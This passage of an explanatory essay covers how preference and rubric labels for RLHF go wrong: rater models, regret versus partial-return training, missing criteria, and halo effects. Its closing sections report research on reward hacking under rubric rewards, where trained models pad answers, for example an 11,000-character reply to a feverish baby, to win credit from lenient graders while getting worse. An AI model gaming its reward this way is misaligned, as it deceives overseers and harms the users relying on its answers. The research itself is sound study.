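Two models predict these choices. Both predict that two-thirds of raters who value brevity pick X and one-third pick Y. For raters who value accuracy, model 1 predicts that one-third pick Y and two-thirds pick Z, while model 2 predicts that two-thirds pick Y and one-third pick Z.

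The predictive likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to all nine choices together, given what each rater values. For model 1 it is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, or about 0.0033. For model 2 it is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵, or about 0.0008. Model 1 predicts the choices better, giving them four times the probability that model 2 does.

The inferential likelihood is the probability that a learner using the model gives to what all nine raters actually value, after seeing their choices. Both models identify everyone who picked X or Z, so only the three raters who picked Y matter. The learner starts with equal priors. Under model 1, both kinds of rater pick Y one-third of the time, so the learner stays at 1/2 for each of the three:

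model 1: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 = 0.125

Under model 2, raters who value accuracy are twice as likely to pick Y, so the learner gives accuracy 2/3 and brevity 1/3. One of the three values brevity and two value accuracy:

model 2: 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27 = 0.148

Model 2 predicts worse but infers better. (An online copy of the paper prints one more factor of 2/3, which would give 8/81, or 0.099, and reverse the result. The models' own probabilities give 4/27.)

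The error comes from the priors, since model 1's predictions match the observed shares exactly. The learner assumes that half of the raters value accuracy, when six of the nine do. Model 2 overestimates how often those raters pick Y, and by chance this cancels the error in the prior. With correct priors of 1/3 and 2/3, model 1 would also reach 4/27, and model 2 would drop to 16/125, or 0.128. A developer who improves one assumption can therefore make the learner worse if another is still wrong. It is unclear whether this happened in the gridworld, and Milli and Dragan say only that it may help explain the result.

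One proposal is to fit models directly for how accurately they infer people's goals, though this is harder to compute. It also requires people whose goals the developer already knows, which is possible in a game with points but rarely with raters.

### The case for expecting a lesson

Lazarski and Fisac defend teaching-aware learners against the charge that these learners are too sensitive to assumptions about people. They point out that a literal learner can leave a person unable to make themselves understood.

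In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the person wants one of two shapes. From the current position, placing a block at the side is the only useful move for shape 1. For shape 2, the side and the top are equally good. If b is the robot's prior belief in shape 1, a literal robot that sees a block go to the side can raise this belief to at most:

2b / (1 + b)

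When b is 0.3, the robot gives shape 1 a probability of 0.46 after the side move, so shape 2 is still more likely and the robot completes it. It also completes shape 2 if the person puts the block on top. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants shape 1 can't get it, whichever move they make. A teaching-aware robot would treat the side move as a signal for shape 1.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to control whether or not its model of people is accurate. That helps someone who means to send a signal, but a person who wanted shape 2 and put a block at the side without thinking would now get shape 1. Someone standing next to a robot may notice the misunderstanding. Raters usually don't see what a model learned from their labels, so they can't correct it, which makes the case for the cautious literal reading stronger for preference labels.

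### Two ways to judge a path

Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler learners that people find easier to teach. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead kept the algorithm and tried to get people to choose in the way it assumes. A revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Their participants compared short paths driven by a van on a grid. An algorithm that learns from such comparisons has to assume what makes one path better than another, and researchers commonly use two rules. Partial return is the sum of the rewards collected along the path. Regret is how much the path falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point:

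regret = best possible total from the start − (partial return + best possible total from where the path ends)

Suppose every move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. The van starts five moves from the destination, so the best total is 50 − 5 = 45. On path P, the van makes three moves straight towards the destination. On path Q, it makes three moves directly away from the destination and picks up a coin on the last one.

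| | Path P | Path Q |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Moves left to the destination | 2 | 8 |
| Best possible total from the end of the path | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 8 = 42 |
| Regret | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 | 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 |

Q is better by 1 point under partial return, and P is better by 5 under regret. Both rules turn the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, so a rater picks Q 73% of the time under partial return and P 99% of the time under regret.

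If raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it treats every vote for P as evidence that P's three squares are worth more than Q's. It may then infer that coins are bad or that certain stretches of road are valuable in themselves, though the raters believe neither.

### Showing raters the numbers

The researchers taught every participant how many points each object and type of road was worth, so the participants knew the true reward that their labels should reflect. The algorithm received only the labels.

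In the simplest experiment, 39 people saw the partial return of each path while choosing, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody was told to use the numbers. For this experiment and three later ones, the table shows the share of choices that matched each rule when it was applied without randomness.

| What the researchers changed | Target rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
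| Showed the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people in the rule | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people in the rule | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
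| Reworded the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters the numbers for either rule moved their choices strongly towards that rule. Part of the change may have come from the groups labelling different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which one path ended early made up about 46% of the labels in the partial-return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. The later experiments avoided this problem by giving each group the same pairs.

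The team also checked whether the labels produced better reward functions. They split each dataset into training sets of various sizes, fitted a reward function to each, and counted how often the resulting driving was near-optimal, meaning at least 90% of the way from random driving to the best possible. Labels from people who saw the numbers generally did better than the control group's when the algorithm assumed the matching rule.

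This experiment is only a proof of concept, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who could show raters the true reward would not need to learn it from them.

### Training raters in a rule

The training experiment had ten people in each group. Those in the partial-return group learned to calculate a path's "score so far" and practised on 18 pairs: six without guidance, six with feedback after a worked example, and six after a warning against choosing a path because the van might score higher later. They then labelled 50 pairs on a new map. The regret group had the same practice with the "biggest possible final score", which ranks paths from the same starting point exactly as regret does.

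Both groups moved significantly towards their rule. But the groups also answered different questions. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial-return group was asked "which path has the highest score so far?". Since that question is almost the rule itself, the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the question.

The researchers also replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended in the worst possible outcome. That removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The groups may therefore differ in more than their training. The main tests also treat each label as a separate observation, although only ten people supplied each group's labels. The evidence is therefore weaker than the small p-values suggest.

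Regret training improved the learned rewards. Partial-return training did not: when the algorithm assumed partial return, its labels produced comparatively poor rewards, even though people had followed the rule. (The paper's conclusion says that all the training led to better learned rewards, which conflicts with its own summary of results.)

The likely reason is that randomly chosen moves produced few useful pairs in which one path ends sooner than the other. If both paths have three moves, adding 2 points to the reward for every move adds 6 to both totals and changes no label. But it changes the best way to drive. A van that loses 1 point per move should reach the destination quickly, while one that gains 1 point per move can do better by driving around forever. The algorithm can learn which of these is right only from pairs in which one path ends sooner. When the team added 50 such pairs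 with labels calculated from the true reward, learning under partial return improved for all the groups.

Another result fits less well with the paper's main idea. An algorithm that assumed partial return learned good rewards from people trained to choose by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work that may explain this. With this mismatch, the algorithm learns how good each move is compared with the best alternative, which is enough to drive well. Closer agreement between raters and algorithm is therefore neither sufficient for a good result nor always necessary.

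### A new game and a new question

Training raters in a game with known points is useful only if they can apply the rule to a task where nobody knows the true reward. In a follow-up, new participants, again ten per group, learned a rule in the delivery game and then labelled paths in a space game with different scenery and points.

Partial return transferred well, with matching choices rising from 60.0% in the control group to 86.3%. Regret did not transfer. The researchers think learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group found it harder to stay focused (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and rated themselves worse at calculating their quantity (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 is very good).

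A difficulty of 2.4 out of 7 is still low, so fatigue may not fully explain the result. The control group already matched regret 72.9% of the time without training, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest that people might do better if they learned to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic.

The regret group's labels produced better learned rewards than the control group's, even though they fitted the rule no better. The team judged these comparisons from graphs without a significance test, so the improvement could be due to chance.

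Rewording the question takes much less effort than training raters. Three groups of nine people were each asked a different question. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The partial-return wording had a modest but significant effect on choices, and the regret wording had none. Labels from both reworded questions led to better learned rewards than the control group's labels.

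The team also tried rewording the question in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. When chance is involved, a good outcome doesn't imply a good decision. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Asking about better decision-making again had no significant effect. Another group saw "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was supposed to draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, it moved people significantly towards regret, a rule that judges decisions. A question written to produce one way of judging can evidently produce another, and researchers would not find out without testing it.

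### Correcting a measurement or dictating the answer

Training raters to choose as an algorithm expects looks a lot like telling them what to say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the training leaves people's underlying reward alone and changes only how they turn it into a choice. For example, a coin is worth 1 point to the van both before and after the training. On this view, the training is something like asking people to give their height in centimetres because the form expects centimetres.

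The reply works within the experiment, where the researchers fixed the reward by teaching it to everyone. It is weaker for raters who bring their own values. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people often construct preferences on the spot, these raters may have no settled reward for the training to leave unchanged, and asking them a new question could create a new preference.

Participants also accepted the regret rule more readily than the partial-return rule. When asked how often they agreed that their rule favored the better path, people trained in regret averaged 6.3 out of 7, while those trained in partial return averaged 4.2. The partial-return group often labelled against its own judgement. Its labels accurately record which path had the higher score so far, but they are poor evidence of which path participants thought was better and would mislead a developer who later reused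 the dataset as a record of preferences.

A practical test is whether two raters with different values could still give different labels after the training. Suppose a developer tells raters to compare the painkiller answers by what would happen if a user acted on them. A rater who worries about ulcers can still choose A, and one who thinks a cold answer drives people away from good advice can still choose B. The instruction changes how they express their values but leaves the choice to them. If the developer instead tells raters that a missing warning outweighs everything else, the second rater has to choose A, and the label records the developer's values.

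The training in the experiment is harder to classify. The researchers told people which practice choices were correct, which they could know only because they had set the points themselves. If the choices involved real values, people given this kind of feedback would learn the developer's answers along with the method. Practising in an invented game avoids this problem but helps only if the method transfers to other tasks, so it matters that regret did not transfer.

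### From paths to single answers

Most RLHF for language models compares complete answers to one prompt, and there the two rules can't disagree. Let M be the value of the best possible answer to the prompt. Nothing follows the answer, so its regret is simply M minus its reward. For answers A and B:

regret of B − regret of A = (M − reward of B) − (M − reward of A) = reward of A − reward of B

So the probability of choosing A is the same under either rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same point and expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks.

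The rules also lead to different choices when a conversation continues. Suppose a chatbot responds to the painkiller question by asking whether the user has ever had a stomach ulcer. That reply contains no advice, so a rater who judges immediate outcomes may prefer answer B. A rater who considers the rest of the conversation may prefer the chatbot's question, because it allows the next answer to be safer.

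How useful the question is depends on what the chatbot will do with the reply. Regret is calculated as if the best possible behavior follows, but *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* argues that raters may not assume this and often shouldn't. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect car that learns from the labels to take it may go over the edge.

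The paper replaces the best possible behavior in the regret rule with the behavior the rater expects from the trained system. In its simplest case, a safe option is worth 0 and a risky one leads to a win or an equal loss, depending on the system's next move. A rater who expects perfect play should choose the risky option. If the trained system would make the losing move more than half the time, following that label makes the system worse. In the paper's simulations, labels that assumed perfect play often produced worse systems than labels based on realistic beliefs.

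The gridworld percentages are no guide to how much training or rewording would change the choices of raters who judge chatbots one answer at a time. In the gridworld, the paths were short, the points were known, and the labelers had little personal stake in whether the van collected a coin. A developer can measure the effect of a new wording with a randomized comparison, as with a rubric or a bonus.

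## How labelling by rubric goes wrong

Raters can understand a rubric, follow it exactly and still produce wrong labels, because the rubric may leave out something that matters.

### A criterion nobody wrote down

Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers to questions about painkillers and writes a rubric that covers accuracy and tone but omits warnings. In 80 pairs, the rubric favors the better answer. In the other 20, it favors an answer that is worse because it lacks an important warning. Raters who follow the rubric exactly will agree with each other on all 100 pairs but choose the better answer in only 80.

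Now suppose that uninformed raters judge the same pairs. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree on only 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), but a majority of five is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.94

The five uninformed raters therefore get about 94 pairs right. Five informed raters all cast the same vote, so they still get 80.

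If the developer can afford only one label per pair, both groups label about 80% of pairs correctly, but their errors affect a reward model differently. The uninformed raters' errors are spread across every kind of pair. When the answer with a warning is better, they still choose it 80% of the time, so over many pairs the reward model learns to score it higher. The informed raters' errors all fall on pairs where a warning decides which answer is better, so the reward model learns to ignore warnings.

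The uninformed raters lose their advantage if they share a bias. Suppose each rater is right on 95% of the 80 ordinary pairs but only 20% of the other 20, where a warm tone often distracts them from a missing warning. Each rater still gets 80 pairs right on average (76 + 4), and agreement rises to 86%. But a majority of five now gets only about 81 right, because the few who notice the missing warning are nearly always outvoted. A larger panel would get even closer to 80. Neither Dawid and Skene's method nor a bonus for matching other raters would correct this.

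Real rubrics tend to leave out what an answer should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria written for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or check whether the content is true carried 8.6%. The researchers note that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble.

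General-purpose rubrics leave out more than rubrics written for a specific prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training with a fixed list of criteria for all prompts produced a worse model than training with rubrics written for each prompt. They attribute this to needs and common mistakes that the fixed list missed.

A developer can look for missing criteria by asking informed raters for an overall verdict as well as criterion scores, then reading the pairs where the two conflict. If several raters prefer answer A although B has the higher total, they will probably mention ulcers in their comments. The developer should also ask for comments on some of the other pairs, so that raters can't avoid extra work by making their verdict match their scores. A sample of labels from uninformed raters provides a further check.

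### When criteria conflict

A rubric can also list every relevant criterion without settling which takes priority. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this leaves the decision to raters. They studied two public datasets of human preferences about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so the team borrowed 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from an earlier project. GPT-4o compared each pair of responses on one principle at a time, with ties allowed. The team called a pair a consensus if at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other, a conflict if two principles favored different responses, and an indifference if no principle favored either. The original painkiller answers would be a conflict, since warnings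 favor A and tone favors B.

Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. Even where there was a consensus, the human label went against it in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which is too strong because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, so a rater with a good reason that wasn't on the list would count as arbitrary. The choice of judge matters too. GPT-4o's preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so in 9.3% and 6.9% of cases. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a later commentary, describes such labels as cases of misreading or ignoring the text, but these raters had no text to read.

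Conflicts between principles are more informative, because they show which principles the raters put first. If warnings and tone conflict in 50 pairs and raters choose the answer with the warning in 40, warnings win 80% of the time. A formula like Bradley-Terry's can turn such shares into a priority score for each principle. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest and being helpful or obedient ranked low, but no principle won every conflict.

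Buyl and colleagues checked whether models learned these priorities in training. Two reward models that they trained on HH-RLHF ordered 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human raters. For the language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 71% and 44%, about the same as before the training (69% and 39%). The raters' priorities seem to have carried over to the reward models but not to the language models. However, the team measured a language model's priorities by having it choose between two responses, and it might follow different priorities when it writes its own.

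A developer can use the same counts to find the criteria that conflict most often, then improve the rubric by stating which takes priority. Narrowing the criteria is less reliable. Buyl and colleagues warn that it reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs that no criterion covers. If the raters have what Coyne calls authority, the developer should only record how they resolve conflicts.

### Criteria that change during grading

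People who write criteria often revise them once they start grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed this in developers who were evaluating language model outputs, and called it criteria drift. Grading outputs helped the developers work out what they wanted. The paper considers whether their criteria would settle after another hour or two, but it also found that the criteria depended on the particular outputs, so a new model could lead to more changes.

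Revising the criteria usually improves the rubric, but it leaves the dataset with labels made under two standards. Suppose a developer passes 100 answers and then adds a requirement to warn about ulcers. If 10 of those answers lack the warning, they would now fail, but there is no way to identify them from the labels.

The paper suggests asking raters to regrade after a rubric update. They don't have to regrade everything if the developer stores the rubric version with each label. A new requirement can turn a pass into a fail but not the reverse, so raters only need to recheck earlier passes. With preference labels, they can skip pairs in which both answers, or neither, meet the new criterion, as long as their views on the other criteria haven't changed.

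Newer methods revise rubrics automatically. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the errors of the model being trained to rewrite criteria and adjust their weights, while trying to keep the original requirements. A rising score could then mean either better answers or an easier rubric, so the developer also needs a fixed test. *MetaRubric* uses three stronger graders to evaluate answers to a separate set of prompts.

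### Criteria that raters cannot apply

Some criteria are clear to the people who write them but too difficult for the people who must apply them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The rubric covered nine behaviors in three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's view of what happened or who was to blame.

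Suppose someone writes that a friend who hasn't replied must hate them. A reply could soothe them ("Being ignored hurts"), reframe the situation ("She may just be busy"), or endorse the belief ("She clearly doesn't care about you"). The last reply may feel supportive while making things worse.

Two clinically trained annotators scored 60 replies. Ninety-four adults without clinical training scored the same replies and 30 more, with about three people per reply. Raters first marked whether each behavior was present, then rated its strength.

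| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Reliability of one lay rater (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Behaviors both experts found that the lay majority also found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviors both experts ruled out that the lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The lay raters had a simplified version of the rubric, so they were informed raters, yet they missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsing that both experts had found. By the formula for panel reliability given earlier, a reliability of 0.80 would require about 10 lay raters per reply for soothing and about 46 for endorsing. A panel of 46 would give consistent labels but could still miss cases that most of its members miss.

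An overall rating would not have revealed the problem either. GPT-5.6 endorsed more and reframed less when told to reply as a close friend than when told to reply as a therapist. But lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Giving difficult criteria to people with the right training works for soothing, on which the experts agreed well. On endorsing, the experts' kappa was only 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the developer should find out whether they share a definition before giving them that criterion. LLM graders agreed fairly well with the two experts' average scores on all three groups (kappas of 0.63 to 0.72). Chi and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the graders are better than the experts, because an average contains less random error than one person's scores. The graders would also reproduce any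 confusion in the experts' definition of endorsing.

### One impression behind every score

In a halo effect, a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their scores on separate criteria. In the earlier painkiller example, answer A beats B by 0.75 to 0.67 with equal weights. If B's pleasant tone leads a rater to give it 2 for warnings instead of 0, B rises to 0.83 and wins. The developer would see three separate scores, even though tone had influenced two of them.

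Yang and colleagues, who compared rubrics with direct choices in legal work, cite earlier research that found halo effects in rubric scoring. Hosking and colleagues measured a similar effect. An assertive tone led crowd workers to report fewer factual errors in outputs that contained more of them.

Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because a good answer is often good in several ways. In the larger part of Chi and colleagues' study, two LLM graders scored 8,930 replies. Scores for soothing and reframing had a correlation of 0.31, which could come from a halo effect or from replies that did both. Scores for endorsing and soothing had almost no correlation (0.04), so the graders apparently didn't give a reply high marks on everything just because it sounded kind.

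To separate the two explanations, the developer can write a warm and a cold version of the same answer, with identical facts and warnings, and give each version to different raters. Any difference in the warnings score must come from the tone. If the scores differ, the developer can have separate raters score each criterion, so that the person checking warnings isn't also asked about tone. That person will still notice the tone, so this may only reduce the effect.

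### Labels that lose their reasons

When a rater marks an answer as a fail, the dataset usually doesn't record which part of the rubric led to the decision. The developer then can't tell whether the rater applied the rubric, misread it or ignored it.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes guideline-centered annotation, in which raters see the guidelines but not the labels they lead to. Raters record every guideline that applies to an item, and the researchers later convert these records into labels. For the painkiller answers, a rater would mark "doesn't mention kidney disease" without knowing whether that fails the answer. If the developer changes what counts as a fail, the researchers can update all the labels with a new conversion rule, without anyone rating the answers again.

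The team tried the method on 200 news sentences, which raters had to classify as subjective or objective using 12 guidelines. One pair of raters assigned labels in the usual way, and another pair recorded guidelines. Each pair did two batches of 100.

| | Usual labelling | Guideline-centered |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the final label (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Agreement on which guidelines applied (alpha) | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
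| Time per batch | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

The annotators who recorded guidelines often chose different guidelines but gave the same label. Ordinary agreement figures would not show this. The annotators who worked in the usual way said they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on and looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. Their labels may still have followed the guidelines from memory, but there is no record to check. With only two people per method, the differences in agreement could reflect who was in each pair.

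Hiding the labels does not guarantee that raters follow the guidelines, although Ruggeri and colleagues argue that it does. Raters can often guess which label a guideline leads to, decide on the label first and then pick a guideline that fits. The method makes this harder than asking for both a label and a reason would. But it took two and a half times as long, so a developer might use it only on a sample of items, to find out which guidelines raters confuse.

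### The case for rubric rewards

A rater who misapplies a criterion gets one label wrong. If a model trains directly on rubric scores, the same mistake can spread to many of the model's answers, because training reinforces any kind of answer that scores well. Still, there is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve a model.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model on medical and science questions. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini graded the trained model's answers against them. The best version's relative improvement over a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall 1-to-10 ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% may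 come from answers that suited that grader. This is less likely to explain the 7%, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

In a further test, training on overall ratings gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning that answer into a rubric raised it to 35.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from showing the grader the reference answer. Rubrics written by humans did about as well, at 34.8%.

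The best evidence from human judges still comes from Goel and colleagues, whose experts preferred the rubric-trained model's research plans for 70% of goals.

### Graders that give credit too easily

Three of the people behind *Rubrics as Rewards* also worked on the study by Mahmoud and colleagues of what goes wrong with such rewards. The team trained models with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then used a panel of three leading models to check the grading. At regular intervals, the team calculated the share of criteria with newly earned credit that all three panel models rejected.

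With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. About 36% of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming ulcers when the criterion asked for ulcers and kidney disease. In 35%, the grader counted something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but different. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some of the false credits for partial answers, though the study didn't test this.

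A better grader costs more, so the team also looked for a cheap way to tell when to stop training. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rose as the model learned what the rubric asked for. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four main training runs, and with the weak grader it stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's scores.

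### Higher scores and worse answers

Accurate grading does not fix a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

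The uninformed scores suggest why. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Language models usually favor longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is more convincing. But all the judges were models, and the team ran the training only once in each setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and traced much of it to the way rewards add up criteria. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its rubric score on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Physicians had written separate criteria to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, and the model's score on those fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the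 physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

When a reward is a sum of scores, a model can make up for a missing decision by adding easy extras. Researchers showed this before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the change from a harmless rewording.

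The damage depends on the task. In writing tasks, LLM judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model, and the researchers don't know why writing was unharmed.

### Changing how the criteria add up

As a remedy, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, three about safety (ulcers, kidney disease and the maximum dose) and two extras (drink water, read the leaflet). Answer C meets every criterion except the one about ulcers, and answer D meets only the three safety criteria.

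| | Sum of criteria | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0 + 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Answer D | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/5 + 0 = 0.6 |

Grouping reverses the order because the extras can no longer make up for the missing ulcer warning. The researchers also added a failure clause to each group, which cancels that group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

Using groups and failure clauses raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and also raised the rubric score, to 35.0. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them gave 34.9. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked about as well, at 36.7, and Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results that way. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped (27.1). None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. Credit from different groups still adds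 up, so longer answers still have an advantage. The researchers reached 66.3 by training the model to imitate good answers from the same data, with no rubric reward, but this lowered its scores on other medical and science tests.

Other remedies change the rubric or how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model doesn't always train against the same list. Leaving out criteria may stop a model from exploiting a particular one, but it can't add a criterion the rubric lacks.

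Goel and colleagues' success with research plans is still hard to reconcile with the medical results. Their cap on length probably doesn't fully explain the difference. A longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria, but shortening the answers did little in the medical experiment. Their seven general guidelines, including one against overlooked flaws, work much like a group of criteria that must all be met, and may have stopped the model from earning credit for merely mentioning a point. Nobody has tested this by training the same model on medical questions with and without those guidelines.
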